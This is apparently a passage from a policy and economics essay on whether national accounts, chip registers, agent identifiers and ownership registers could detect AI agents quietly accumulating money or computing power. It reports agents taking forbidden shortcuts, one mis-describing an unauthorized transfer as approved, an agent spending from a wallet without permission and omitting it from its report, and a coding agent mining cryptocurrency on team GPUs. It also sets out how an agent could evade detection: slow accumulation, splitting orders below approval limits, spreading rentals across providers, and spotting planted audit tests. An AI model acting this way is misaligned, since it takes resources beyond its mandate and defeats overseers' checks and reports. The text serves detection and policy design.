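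The successful studies had four advantages. They compared two independent records of the same thing, the sums were very large, the discrepancy lasted for decades, and the people behind it had an obvious motive. No published study appears to have applied these methods to AI agents, so we can only infer how far each advantage carries over.

The tax motive was precise enough to predict how people would move their money. In July 2005, the European Union began taxing interest from Swiss accounts, but only accounts in a person's own name, not those held through shell companies. Zucman reports that within a year, Europeans' share of Swiss deposits fell by 10 percentage points, while the share of tax havens, where the shell companies were based, rose by 8. The theory of instrumental goals is much vaguer. It suggests that some agents may want money and computing power, which nearly every company wants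 too.

A new reporting rule might provide a clearer test. If regulators made banks report every account that software operates, and money then moved quickly into crypto wallets outside the rule, somebody would be avoiding it, but that could easily be the accounts' human owners, who may just want less paperwork.

For now, an AI agent's holdings would be hard to find this way because they would likely be small. The missing $4.5 trillion stood out from the other errors in the data because it was so large. If an agent had taken $1 billion, that would be at most a hundredth of the uncertainty about China's securities in Zucman's figures.

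Slow detection is probably a problem too. Statisticians noticed the world's missing assets in the 1970s, Zucman published his explanation about forty years later, and most governments began exchanging bank data only in 2017. Companies have only recently begun using capable AI agents, and developers often replace the underlying models within months, so a behavior specific to one model might disappear before anyone has two years of data on it. But a hoard that grew quickly would be easier to notice than offshore wealth, which took about two decades to rise from 2 to 10 percent of world GDP.

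A second record looks more achievable, at least for computing power. Statisticians could extend the chip count from a single company to a whole country by comparing chip makers' sales with what data center owners report. Any missing chips would be like Luxembourg's fund shares. Smuggling, breakage and careless inventories could explain all of them, but investigators would at least have something to look for. Electricity use could provide another check, but it would have a problem similar to the Ukrainian one, because the power needed for a given amount of computing changes with every generation of chips.

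Tax authorities will begin exchanging reports from crypto service providers in 2027, according to the OECD's *International community meets in New Delhi to reflect on latest advances* (2025). If statisticians had access to these reports, they could subtract the reported coins from all the coins on a public ledger. The remainder would include the coins of any AI agent that keeps its own keys, along with those of many private investors and of people who have lost their passwords.

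These checks would help most when an agent takes resources unlawfully, because no job in the victim's records would explain the extra power its programs used. Overbuying with an employer's money and economy-wide absorption may not leave any mismatch.

An agent that lawfully holds assets through a company would also leave no gap for Zucman's method to detect, just as a family leaves none when it keeps its Luxembourg fund shares at a bank in Paris, where French statisticians can see them.

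Profit shifting looks like a more promising model here, because much of it is lawful and economists found it from unusual ratios of profits to wages rather than from missing entries. An AI agent's company with no payroll would have a very unusual ratio, but so do many subsidiaries that multinationals set up for tax reasons. Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman could detect those subsidiaries as a group because they cluster in low-tax countries. Companies run by AI agents have no known reason to cluster, unless a country that allowed companies without human members began to attract them.

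## How large a capture would have to be to be noticed

Offshore wealth showed up in the accounts because it came to trillions of dollars. For resource gathering by AI agents to show up the same way, the first two premises of the argument for detection have to hold: some agents seek resources for ends their principals did not choose, and the amounts become large. There is a fair amount of evidence from 2025 and 2026 on the first premise and very little on the second.

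### Experiments with forbidden shortcuts

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten AI models on seven tasks that a remote office worker might do. Every task had an official route and a shortcut that usually broke the rules. In one task, a cloud service was running out of budget, and the agent could take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, it could run a job on graphics chips (GPUs) under an account with more privileges than its own. Other shortcuts included overriding shutdown controls and leaving hidden notes for later sessions.

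Each model did each task three times under each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs. Agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 percent. The table shows seven of the conditions, with some counts calculated from the differences in the paper.

| Condition | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| Same, with monitoring | 6 |
| Same, with critical stakes | 4 |
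| Rules vague | 14 |
| Shortcut allowed and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut allowed but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

Agents rarely broke a clear rule when the official route worked, but they broke one much more often when they could not finish the task any other way. In 18 of the 86 cases, the rules allowed the shortcut, so those agents did nothing unauthorized.

The budget task shows a typical case. With the official route blocked, the model GLM-5.1 cut the service's costs as far as it safely could, was still 500 credits short, and then took that amount from another team. GPT-5.5, in the same position, reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. GLM-5.1 broke a rule, but this isn't resource capture because it took only what the task still needed and spent it on the task.

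Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed all 86 cases and found that in 83 the agent was taking a shortcut to finish its task. In 74 of those, it had tried the official route first. They found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users' interests, but some final reports were false. For example, one model described an unauthorized transfer as approved by the finance department.

Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. This difference between models fits Thorstad's view that arguments for power-seeking depend on specific assumptions about how a system is built. The kind of resource may matter too. The budget task and two tasks about maintenance and shutdown produced 73 of the cases. The GPU task and a task about moving crypto tokens produced at most 11 in 480 runs.

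The 5.1 percent comes from short tasks with no real money involved, and one condition in eight blocked the official route on purpose, so it does not estimate how often agents misbehave at work. Results like these also depend heavily on wording. An earlier experiment found that models often sabotaged attempts to shut them down, but a follow-up traced much of this to ambiguous instructions. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on AI scheming to 1970s attempts to teach apes language, when researchers relied too much on anecdotes and credited the animals with human traits. *Instrumental Choices* avoids the worst of these problems by comparing matched conditions, which makes its low rates more believable.

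### Shops, wallets and mined coins

Evidence from agents with real budgets is more anecdotal. In 2025, in an experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model set prices, ordered stock and dealt with customers. It lost roughly $200 of the $1,000 it started with, partly because it mistakenly gave customers discounts and sold them metal cubes for less than it had paid. Current models are far more capable and would probably do better, but the experiment shows that an agent can lose its employer's money without keeping any of it.

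*A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that on June 26, 2026, an internal OpenAI research model was updating a crypto trading app, failed to get free tokens for a test, and paid the fees from a wallet it had no permission to use. This was not a mistake of the kind described above. The tokens belonged to a test network and had little real value, and the model spent them on its task, as GLM-5.1 did. But *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* (Ofonagoro, 2026) adds that the model left the spending out of its report. The omission matters more here than the sum, because national accounts depend on companies reporting what they spend.

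The closest known case to resource capture involves computing power. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report from a team linked to Alibaba, describes a coding agent called ROME that used some of the team's GPUs to mine cryptocurrency during training. Nobody had asked for this, so the case fits the definition better than the others. It is still weak evidence of a lasting goal, because training can reinforce many kinds of odd behavior and mining coins does not imply a plan to spend them.

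More cases may well exist. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its latest models after dozens of incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the headline of Slashdot's *After Dozens of Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, OpenAI Pauses Model Training* (2026). Agents do sometimes take things without permission, nearly always to finish the job, but no public case appears to show an agent building up money or computing power over time for its own use. The first premise is therefore plausible but not established.

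### From small sums to large ones

The second premise requires the small sums to add up. No statistical office appears to publish a figure for how much agents pay out, and one would be hard to define because agents differ in how much they decide, from almost nothing when an assistant buys the jacket its owner picked to a lot when it chooses a company's suppliers.

If agents spent a hypothetical $100 billion a year for their principals and diverted 1 percent, they would capture $1 billion a year. An agent that rented a thousand chips day and night for a year, at an assumed $2 an hour each, would spend about $17.5 million.

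Small errors by many agents add up to much more if the agents err in the same direction. Suppose a million purchasing agents each misjudge what their company needs by $10,000 a year. If each is equally likely to buy too much or too little, independently of the rest, most of the errors cancel, and the net total is typically around $10 million ($10,000 times the square root of a million). If they all run on one model that makes them all buy too much, the total is $10 billion. Hadfield and Koh similarly argue that AI shoppers' mistakes can distort prices if the mistakes share a bias. A shared bias seems realistic because a few companies supply the leading models. The extra purchases would still be waste rather than capture unless the agents put them to some use of their own.

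### How much the accounts miss anyway

US output was running at about $33.0 trillion a year in the third quarter of 2026, according to Equibles' *Gross Domestic Product (GDP)*. The small percentage errors statisticians make in measuring this total amount to huge sums of money.

FRED's *Gross Domestic Product (GDP); Statistical Discrepancy, Transactions* puts the statistical discrepancy, the gap between total spending and total income, at $230 billion in 2025, $296 billion in 2024, $326 billion in 2023 and almost exactly zero in 2022. (These figures predate BEA's annual update of September 30, 2026, which may have changed them.)

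The jump in the discrepancy in 2023 is a good example of a false alarm. If AI agents sold services for final use through companies that reported no income to anyone, the discrepancy would rise because GDP would include the customers' spending but the matching income would be missing. The discrepancy rose by $326 billion in 2023, when hardly any AI system could manage money on its own.

Changes of this kind are common. In FRED's *Gross Domestic Product (GDP); Statistical Discrepancy as a Percentage of GDP, Transactions*, the discrepancy has moved by an average of half a percent of GDP from one year to the next since 2000, or about $165 billion at today's GDP. The largest move in that period, between 2006 and 2007, would be about $530 billion today.

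Revisions add more noise. *Revisions to Gross Domestic Product, Gross Domestic Income, and Their Major Components* (Fixler, de Francisco and Schaaf, 2024) compares BEA's early estimates for 1999 to 2022 with its latest ones. On average, growth in current-dollar GDP changed by 1.29 percentage points at an annual rate between the first estimate and the latest, or about $26 billion of output in a quarter. Investment, which includes server purchases, is much harder to measure at first. The average revision was 3.23 points for equipment and intellectual property and 9.03 points for business structures, which include data centers.

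Even with these revisions, the figures are useful for their normal purposes. The first estimate gets the direction of GDP right 97 percent of the time. Policymakers mostly want to know whether the economy is growing and roughly how fast, and an error of $26 billion hardly matters for that.

Recent revisions have been typical in size or a little larger. Modern Distribution Management's *Final Estimate* (2026) gives BEA's successive estimates of inflation-adjusted GDP growth in the first quarter of 2026 as 2.0, 1.6 and 2.1 percent. In September, BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026) revised the figure again, to 2.5 percent. The same release cut the estimated second-quarter rise in corporate profits by $16.9 billion, to $384.0 billion. Total corporate profits would include those of an agent's company.

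BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised estimated inflation-adjusted growth from 3.4 to 4.3 percent. President Trump called the change a "massive, and purposeful, error" and demanded an investigation. In Econbrowser's *Trump on Economic Statistics* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn replied that BEA always revises its estimates as new data come in. The 0.9-point revision is just under twice the 0.47-point average for this stage, so it is not very unusual. Anyone who looked for AI agents in such figures would also be tempted to read intent into ordinary noise.

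Errors in the records of who owes what to whom are at least as large. The household sector's discrepancy, for example, is about minus $867 billion. FRED's *Statistical discrepancy* shows that the unexplained amount in US transactions with other countries went from plus $129 billion in the first quarter of 2025 to minus $182 billion in the third.

| Amount | Dollars |
|---|---|
| Loss in Project Vend | About $200 |
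| A thousand rented chips for a year (hypothetical) | $17.5 million |
| A million agents with a shared bias (hypothetical) | $10 billion |
| November revision to output in the third quarter of 2026 | $12 billion |
| Average revision to one quarter's output | $26 billion |
| Average yearly change in the statistical discrepancy | $165 billion |
| Statistical discrepancy in 2025 | $230 billion |

A capture of a thousand chips running all year would have to be more than nine thousand times as large to match an average yearly change in the discrepancy. Even this comparison overstates how well the accounts could reveal capture, because most capture would not affect the discrepancy at all. When an agent overbuys with its employer's money, recorded spending and the supplier's income rise together, so the discrepancy stays the same.

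The figures also arrive late. BEA publishes its first estimate of GDP about a month after a quarter ends. Its first estimate of income takes about two months, or longer for the last quarter of the year. The Federal Reserve's financial accounts take about ten weeks. BEA revises recent years every September and makes a more thorough revision about every five years.

### How much a falling labor share would prove

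Labor's share of income has several rival explanations, so a fall in it is ambiguous evidence. Bayes' rule shows how ambiguous:

$$\frac{P(C \mid F)}{P(\text{not } C \mid F)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not } C)} \times \frac{P(F \mid C)}{P(F \mid \text{not } C)}$$

C is the hypothesis that agents have captured a given amount, and F is the observation that labor's share fell by at least one percentage point in a year. The last fraction measures how strong the evidence is. If the fall is equally likely with and without capture, the fraction is 1 and the observation is not evidence for or against capture.

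The BLS labor share has fallen by about 0.4 points a year since 2000. Suppose that without capture, yearly changes would follow a bell curve around that average, with a standard deviation of one point, chosen for illustration. Labor's share would then fall by a point or more in about 27 percent of years.

Now suppose companies run by agents add some output in one year without paying any wages. Nonfarm business produces about $25 trillion a year, so $100 billion of such output lowers labor's share by about 0.2 points. If someone starts out thinking there is a 1 percent chance of capture on the given scale, this is where a one-point fall should leave them:

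| Output of the agents' companies | Effect on labor's share | Chance of a one-point fall | Probability of capture after the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | –0.02 points | 28% | 1.03% |
| $100 billion | –0.2 points | 35% | 1.3% |
| $500 billion | –1.0 point | 67% | 2.4% |

Even in the last row, where capture alone would cause a one-point fall, observing such a fall raises the probability of capture only from 1 to 2.4 percent, because falls that large are common without capture.

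The answer depends on the assumed volatility. If the standard deviation were half a point, a one-point fall would raise the probability in the $100 billion case to 1.9 percent rather than 1.3. Under the original volatility assumption, five such falls in a row would raise it to 3.2 percent if the agents added another $100 billion every year and the falls were otherwise independent. They probably would not be, since trade, concentration and tax rules can also push labor's share down for years at a time. The example also uses the case most favorable to detection. Overbuying and theft barely affect labor's share, so a fall in it is almost no evidence of either.

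### Ten million dollars, doubling every three months

Rapid growth could in principle solve the problem of size, because anything that keeps doubling eventually exceeds any fixed amount of noise. Suppose an agent starts with $10 million and doubles its holdings every three months:

$$H(t) = \$10 \text{ million} \times 2^{t/3}$$

where t is in months. The holdings pass $1 billion after 20 months, with no visible effect on national figures. After about three and a half years they are growing by $165 billion a year, which is the average yearly change in the statistical discrepancy. But a change of average size is by definition nothing special. To stand out, the holdings would have to grow by more than $530 billion in a year, the largest move since 2000, and that takes about four years.

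By then there isn't much time left to stop the agent. If its holdings cross the threshold at the start of a quarter, statisticians wait three months for the quarter to end and about two more for the first income figures. In those five months the holdings more than triple. The table uses 10 percent of today's GDP, or $3.3 trillion, as an arbitrary point at which the agent would be very hard to stop.

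| Holdings double every | Time until they grow by $530 billion in a year | Time from then to $3.3 trillion | Warning left after a five-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4 years | 8 months | 3 months |
| 6 months | 8 years | 13 months | 8 months |
| 12 months | 17 years | 20 months | 15 months |

Three months is too short to wait for another quarter of data to confirm the first, so the accounts give the least warning when growth is most dangerous. If statisticians waited for BEA's annual update, the fastest-growing agent could pass $3.3 trillion before they saw it.

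These figures are too optimistic about detection through official statistics, because they are based on the assumption that all the holdings show up in the discrepancy. But official statistics are not the only source of warning, so a smaller capture could still be noticed. An agent whose holdings grew by $530 billion in a year, mostly in servers, would be a bigger buyer than the five largest US technology firms combined were in 2025. Chip makers, banks and electricity companies would have to deal with it every day, and some of their employees would presumably wonder who the customer was.

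No known agent has sustained growth anywhere near this fast. It would be difficult because doubling every three months means growing sixteenfold in a year, and the supply of chips and power grows far more slowly. A slower-growing agent is more realistic. The accounts would in theory give more warning of it, but it would also spend many more years below the threshold.

### An agent that knows what statisticians watch

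Statistical offices publish their methods and past errors, so a capable agent could work out how large a change would look unusual. At first it would not need to use this knowledge, because holdings of $1 billion are too small to notice in the national totals even if no one tries to hide them.

A larger agent could gather resources slowly. If it diverted $165 billion of unreported income every year, it would have $3.3 trillion after 20 years, and the statistical discrepancy would be about half a percent of GDP higher throughout. A steady gap in one direction also has precedent. The discrepancy was positive in every year from 1965 to 1997, and in 1993 it reached 2.3 percent of GDP, equivalent to about $750 billion today.

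Honest bookkeeping would hide an agent's company from this test even better. If the company reports its income and pays its taxes, spending and income match and the discrepancy does not change, so an agent trying to evade the test has a reason to report accurately.

Other indicators cost more to manipulate. The agent's company in the earlier example earns $100 with no staff and has $60 left after the normal return on its servers. If statisticians began to look for companies without payrolls, the agent could hire people. To match the average labor share for nonfarm business, it would have to pay them $52.80, leaving only $7.20. Watching an indicator can therefore slow capture even if it never catches anyone. But this works only if somebody looks at individual companies, since one firm's payroll has no visible effect on the national labor share.

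Current models do not seem to plan around observers this carefully. Monitoring made no clear difference in *Instrumental Choices*, where agents took the forbidden shortcut 6 times in 210 runs with monitoring and 4 times without it. False reports are a more immediate problem than clever evasion. BEA's estimates begin with forms that companies fill in, and as companies hand their bookkeeping to AI, the agent that spent the money may also fill in the form.

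## What new statistics would be needed

The existing accounts spread AI over so many industries that even its total size is hard to measure. Korinek's model of absorption treats machines as a population of their own, and he has since tried to measure that population with real data. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates "AI GDP", the value that AI computation creates, by treating AI as a separate country.

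### A country made of data centers

Korinek and McKelvey imagine that all of America's data centers and AI research labs are on one island. The island buys electricity and human labor from the mainland and sells it AI services, such as answers to questions and computer code. Its GDP is the value of its final products minus the inputs it imported to make them. Training a new model counts as a final product that stays on the island, because it is an investment in what they call "model capital".

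No agency measures how much computing AI does, so estimates rely on electricity use. A given mix of chips does a fairly predictable amount of work per unit of electricity. Suppose data centers use 14 billion kilowatt-hours in a year, and each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its cooling. The chips then ran for a combined 10 billion hours, and if each chip rents for $2 an hour, that computing was worth $20 billion.

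The real calculation starts from outside projections of data centers' electricity use and distinguishes many types of chip. It assumes that the rent for each type stays constant. By this method, the United States used $219 billion of AI computing in 2025, up from $37 billion in 2023. Average capacity in 2025 was equal to about 10.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, the usual unit of comparison.

As a check, Korinek and McKelvey also estimate the stock of chips by adding up chip makers' quarterly sales. This estimate covers the whole world and grew by 166 percent in 2025, compared with 142 percent for the US estimate. They find that the two agree after allowing for the difference in coverage. A second, largely independent record helped Zucman find hidden wealth, but these two estimates are too rough for a gap between them to mean much. The one based on sales assumes that chips are always equally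 busy.

The sum for 2025 is:

| | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Computing for training and research | +109.58 |
| AI services | +164.38 |
| Labor in data centers | –0.38 |
| Electricity | –11.90 |
| Labor for AI services | –10.96 |
| **AI GDP** | **250.72** |

That is about as much as the revenue of US passenger airlines, and less than 1 percent of US GDP.

### Growth of 2,600 percent a year

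AI GDP grew by about 145 percent in dollar terms in 2025. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that it grew by 2,658 percent after adjusting for prices. Nearly all of the difference comes from the price index.

For AI services, the index follows the cheapest model at each level of performance on standard tests. At constant performance, the price of a token, roughly a word fragment, fell by about 97 percent a year. Answers became about 2.2 times longer each year, so the price of a complete answer fell by about 94 percent. A dollar therefore bought about 16 times as much AI as a year earlier. Spending on AI services grew by a factor of 2.4, so the quantity of services bought grew by a factor of about 39. Training grew by a factor of about nine, because computing capacity tripled and better algorithms made each unit of computing roughly three times as effective.

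Using a different index, Bontadini and colleagues estimated that the price of AI services, adjusted for capability, fell by 38.5 percent a year. With that figure, the same spending implies that AI services grew by a factor of about 4 instead of 39.

Korinek and McKelvey's real AI GDP for 2025 is $31.2 trillion in 2023 prices, close to the GDP of the United States. That is what the AI output of 2025 would have cost at 2023 prices, but people would have bought far less of it at those prices, so the figure doesn't mean that AI produced as much as everyone else combined. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that the link between test scores and economic value is uncertain, partly because people use powerful models for simple jobs. As an upper bound, they calculate that US growth in 2025 would have been 4 percentage points higher if all of the quality improvement had passed into final goods.

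Economists have worried before that GDP was missing a new technology. Studies of computer chips and the internet found real mismeasurement, but too little to explain the slowdown in productivity growth. Korinek and McKelvey accept this and don't claim that mismeasured AI materially changes today's headline figures. They argue that chips and websites made people more productive, so their effect was limited by how much human time and attention there was to improve. In the future, AI might replace human labor, and then that limit would no longer apply.

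The argument seems sound if AI replaces people on a large scale, but the totals show little sign of that so far. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), finds that most firms use AI lightly or not at all and that its effects on productivity still look small.

### Could AI GDP show capture?

If AI systems were increasingly working for themselves, the island should keep more of what it makes and export less, so the output that stays there is the natural place to look. This is an inference from Korinek and McKelvey's method, since they did not design AI GDP to detect resource capture.

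Training came to $109.58 billion of the $273.96 billion of final products in 2025, or 40 percent. It was also 40 percent in 2023 and 2024. The share never moves because it follows from two assumptions. If s is the share of computing that goes to training, and AI services sell for 1.5 times the cost of the computing behind them, the share of output that stays on the island is

$$\frac{s}{s + 1.5(1-s)}$$

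Korinek and McKelvey set s, the share of computing that goes to training, at one half in every year because they had little more than anecdotes about the true split. If the share were 70 percent, the island would keep 61 percent of its output, and if it were 30 percent, only 22 percent. This difference would be barely noticeable in total AI GDP, which would be about $233 billion at a 70 percent share instead of $251 billion.

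Chip purchases don't change AI GDP either. The mainland makes the chips, so each one counts as both an investment by the island and an import, and the two cancel out. An agent could order a million chips, and AI GDP wouldn't change until it switched them on.

The island's trade balance might be more informative. In 2025 it exported $164 billion of services and imported $23 billion of electricity and labor. If it also imported $300 billion of chips and buildings, it took in about $159 billion more than it sent out. In an ordinary investment boom, people accept such a deficit because they expect more services later. A deficit that lasted decades would be suspicious for the same reason as a company that never pays a dividend, and it would take just as long to become evidence.

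The method has one advantage for finding capture because it counts computing whether or not anybody pays for it. Korinek and McKelvey mention this because many chatbots are free. If an agent secretly mined cryptocurrency on its employer's chips, the chips would still use electricity, so the total would include that computing. At present the formula would count half of it as training and half as a service to people. If cloud companies and AI labs reported how much computing they sold and how much they used themselves, statisticians could subtract both from the total and examine what was left.

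One percent of US AI computing in 2025 was worth about $2.2 billion. To notice that much missing, statisticians would need to estimate the total with an error well under 1 percent, and an estimate that starts from projected electricity use is unlikely to be that accurate.

### What statistical offices are building

Korinek and McKelvey suggest that some of their figures could go into a satellite account, a set of extra tables on one theme that uses the same rules as the national accounts but doesn't change the headline figures. BEA has made satellite accounts for outdoor recreation, tourism and the marine economy, among others.

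Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026), in *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP*, explain how BEA would build an account for AI. Statisticians would choose the relevant products, estimate how much of each is related to AI, and identify which industries make them. Choosing the products is difficult because BEA does not classify any industry as AI (BEA, 2026), and its product tables, though detailed, list no product that is purely AI. The official trade data also combine AI chips with other chips.

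Statisticians could fill some of these gaps using Nvidia's financial reports, commercial databases or the wages of data scientists. They could also survey companies directly. A National Science Foundation survey in 2019 found 2,590 companies that spent money on AI research, but later surveys have not consistently included the question. Highfill and colleagues warn that new government data collections would take many years.

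BEA's *Digital Economy* page lists several studies of AI that the bureau has published since January 2025, on how to define AI production and how AI relates to growth, costs and prices. In June 2026 the bureau's director, Vipin Arora, announced that it would publish experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy by the end of the year (Arora 2026). They would cover data center construction, algorithm development and energy use, among other things. In late November, BEA still said the release was planned for 2026, but it now called the subject "super intelligence", the term that an executive order of September 29 requires federal agencies to use.

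BEA also uses AI in its own regional statistics to flag anomalies and fill in missing detail. Flagging anomalies could help catch odd entries, but filling in missing detail could hide gaps by replacing them with plausible numbers.

The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) is planning an AI account too. Its *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account* (September 2026) lists economic ownership among the problems still to solve. That is promising, but it most likely concerns which company or country owns an AI asset, since the account will follow the core principles of the national accounts.

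*Counting AI*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, proposes a quicker approach. AI companies already count the tokens their models process. Under the plan, they would convert these counts into a common unit and report them by industry and region, and the government would publish an index of how intensively each part of the economy uses AI. Reforms to the accounts themselves, such as a separate category for AI equipment, would follow.

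The AI companies would strip out names and add up the figures before handing them over, which would protect privacy but make the index nearly useless for finding an individual agent. If an agent at an insurance company used a billion tokens for a project of its own, the index would show only a slight rise in AI use in insurance.

Even simple new statistics need years of stable questions before they can show a trend. The US Census Bureau asks businesses in a survey whether they use AI. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) shows that the share of the largest firms answering yes rose from about 13 percent in September 2025 to 40.7 percent in October 2026. Much of that rise may come from a change in the question. Until November 2025 the bureau asked about AI in producing goods or services, and since then it has asked about AI in any business function.

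These programs would measure how much AI a country makes or uses. EIG, another Washington think tank, wants the government to answer questions about firms and jobs, and the answers would measure the same thing. None of the plans appears to include a figure for what AI agents decide to buy. The plans are still worthwhile because governments need to know, for example, how quickly income from work might shrink as a source of tax. Korinek and McKelvey want to start now because counting R&D as investment took decades to go from proposal to practice.

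### Statistics about who decides

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring control directly by tracking how much AI systems spend without supervision and what share of major corporate decisions they mainly make, alongside AI's share of GDP. They do not say who would report these figures. The table lists possible arrangements for these and other records, mostly inferred from who already has the information.

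| Record | Who would report | Main cost | Cases where it would help most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised AI spending | Companies | Logging every approval | Overbuying |
| Major decisions made by AI | Company boards | Revealing how firms work | Holding assets through a company, absorption |
| Agent identifiers | AI companies, banks, online shops | Tracking of the agents' users | Overbuying, holding assets through a company |
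| Computing registers | Chip makers, data centers | Trade secrets, security of the sites | Unlawful taking, absorption |
| Registers of true owners | Companies | Owners' privacy | Holding assets through a company |
| Ledgers of agents' output | Companies | Constant monitoring of work | Overbuying |

To measure unsupervised spending, the Census Bureau could add a question to its AI survey, which goes to 200,000 businesses every two weeks, asking how much their software spent last month on orders that no person approved. If companies reported $40 billion a year, agents could have wasted or diverted at most that much through such orders. The total wouldn't show how much of the money they misused.

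The definition is easy to get around. If a company requires approval for orders above $10,000, an agent that wants an extra million dollars of computing can place about a hundred orders of $9,900. The company should report these as unsupervised, but nothing about any single order would look unusual. Approval may also mean very little, since a manager who approves 600 orders in an eight-hour day has an average of 48 seconds for each. The survey also covers only businesses with employees, so an agent's company without staff would never get the form.

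**Corporate decisions.** Of the statistics in this section, only a count of decisions made by AI would distinguish the two countries with identical accounts, one where shareholders chose to reinvest all the profits and one where agents did. The count would also include decisions that owners willingly left to obedient agents, so a high figure would be a reason to investigate further, not evidence of capture.

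It is also hard to tell who made a decision. Suppose a board accepts 997 of an agent's 1,000 recommendations. The recommendations may be excellent, or the board may have stopped reading them. An auditor could check by planting a few bad ones, as airports test baggage screeners with fake weapons. This would take some time and cause some embarrassment, but it would measure supervision much better than a questionnaire. The test would fail if the agent could recognize the planted recommendations and warn the board, because the board would then look more alert than it was.

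### Names and numbers for agents

Counting what AI agents do requires a way to recognize them. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes identifiers that show whether an AI agent is involved in an interaction, and which one. Governments could then get summary statistics on agents' activity. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) would give an identifier to each instance of a system, such as a single chat session, much as every Boeing 747 has its own registration. It argues that identifiers are most warranted for actions with large effects, including financial transactions.

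A bank could use agent identifiers to report how much money agents had moved for each sector, without naming any customer. If payments also carried the identifiers, statisticians could see when a company's agents had tripled their orders while its sales stayed flat. They might also find a company whose payments all came from agents.

The identifier would need to distinguish between agents from the same release. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out that such agents share a version number and a hash, a sort of digital fingerprint of the model. A statistic based on either would count a million separate purchasing agents from one release as a single agent. *TessIndex* (2026), a proposed registry, instead gives each agent a random 96-digit binary number, long enough that no two should ever match.

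A number alone does not show who is responsible. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) therefore proposes a register that links each agent to a legal person and to the documents setting out what it may do. This would help greatly with capture, because an investigator could compare an agent's purchases with its instructions. The closest existing equivalent is the European Union's register of high-risk AI systems, but it probably leaves out most agents.

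An identifier that stays the same would pose a considerable risk to privacy. An agent that books doctors' appointments and buys groceries leaves a fairly complete record of its user's life, and sellers could use the identifier to combine their parts of that record. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) also warns that attackers could use identifiers to target particular agents and their users. Changing the identifier often would reduce both risks but make it harder to notice an agent slowly accumulating money.

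Honest agents would be the easiest to count. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests that businesses that deal only with agents could refuse any without an identifier. A shop that also serves people would find this harder, because an agent could drop its identifier and pose as a human customer. An agent that steals would have good reason to do this, so identifiers would be a poor way to measure theft, although they might make it harder for the agent to spend the stolen money.

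### Registers of machines and owners

A register of computing power would list who has large numbers of AI chips and where the chips are. It would burden businesses less than most of these ideas because a few companies make nearly all the chips. The United States briefly had a similar rule. An executive order of October 2023 required anyone with a very large computing cluster to report its location and capacity, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

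A cluster needed tens of thousands of H100s to reach the threshold in that order. A thousand chips, which an agent could rent for about $17.5 million a year, would have been far below it. They are also only about one in 10,000 of the H100-equivalents in Korinek and McKelvey's estimate. A lower threshold would catch more, but it would also cover many universities and ordinary companies. A public list of sites would help thieves and foreign spies, so only totals could be published.

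A chip register would measure how much machinery AI uses across the economy better than purchase data do. Like any count of chips, it could reveal stolen or smuggled machines but not an agent that takes over chips without moving them. Catching an agent that rents chips would also require cloud companies to report their customers, and the agent could still escape notice by renting 50 chips from each of 20 providers.

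For companies, the equivalent is a register of the people who ultimately own or control them. The UK has had one since 2016. It generally lists anyone with more than 25 percent of the shares or votes, and a company with no such person has to say so. A company without human members, if the law allowed one, might have to make that statement too. A statistician could compare the list of companies that made it with a list of firms that have no staff. Many companies would remain on both lists, because a company with lots of small shareholders can truthfully make the same statement.

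Governments have had trouble keeping these registers open. In 2022 the European Union's highest court struck down general public access to them because it violated people's privacy. In the United States, companies began reporting their owners to the Treasury in 2024, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the country. Statisticians already handle confidential data, so they could work without public access, but someone would still have to collect the owners' names.

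People usually get around an ownership register by paying somebody to lend their name. An agent might not need to do that, because a founder who set up its company and forgot about it is still the true owner on paper. Regulators could require each owner to appear in person every few years, as some pension funds do to check that their pensioners are still alive. That would find forgotten companies, but millions of small business owners would have to attend a tedious appointment. It would not show whether the owners who appeared knew what their companies were doing.

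BEA is trying to trace American companies' foreign investments through chains of subsidiaries to the country where the money ends up. Its statistics currently show only the first country in the chain. Ownership statistics need similar tracing, but to identify whoever makes the decisions rather than a country.

### Ledgers for what agents produce

*Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (Syed, Akarma and colleagues, 2026) proposes the most detailed records. Every agent or robot above a certain size would have an "activity passport" listing its owner, location, type of work, output, and energy and computing use. A separate ledger would divide the value of each piece of work among people, AI, robots, data and other capital. The aim is to tax automation without treating machines as legal persons, so everything an agent does would go on its owner's balance sheet.

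In their example, a delivery company creates $1 million of value in a month. The ledger assigns 25 percent of this to AI agents and 30 percent to robots, a total of $550,000. After deducting $50,000 of running costs, the company owes a contribution on the remaining $500,000.

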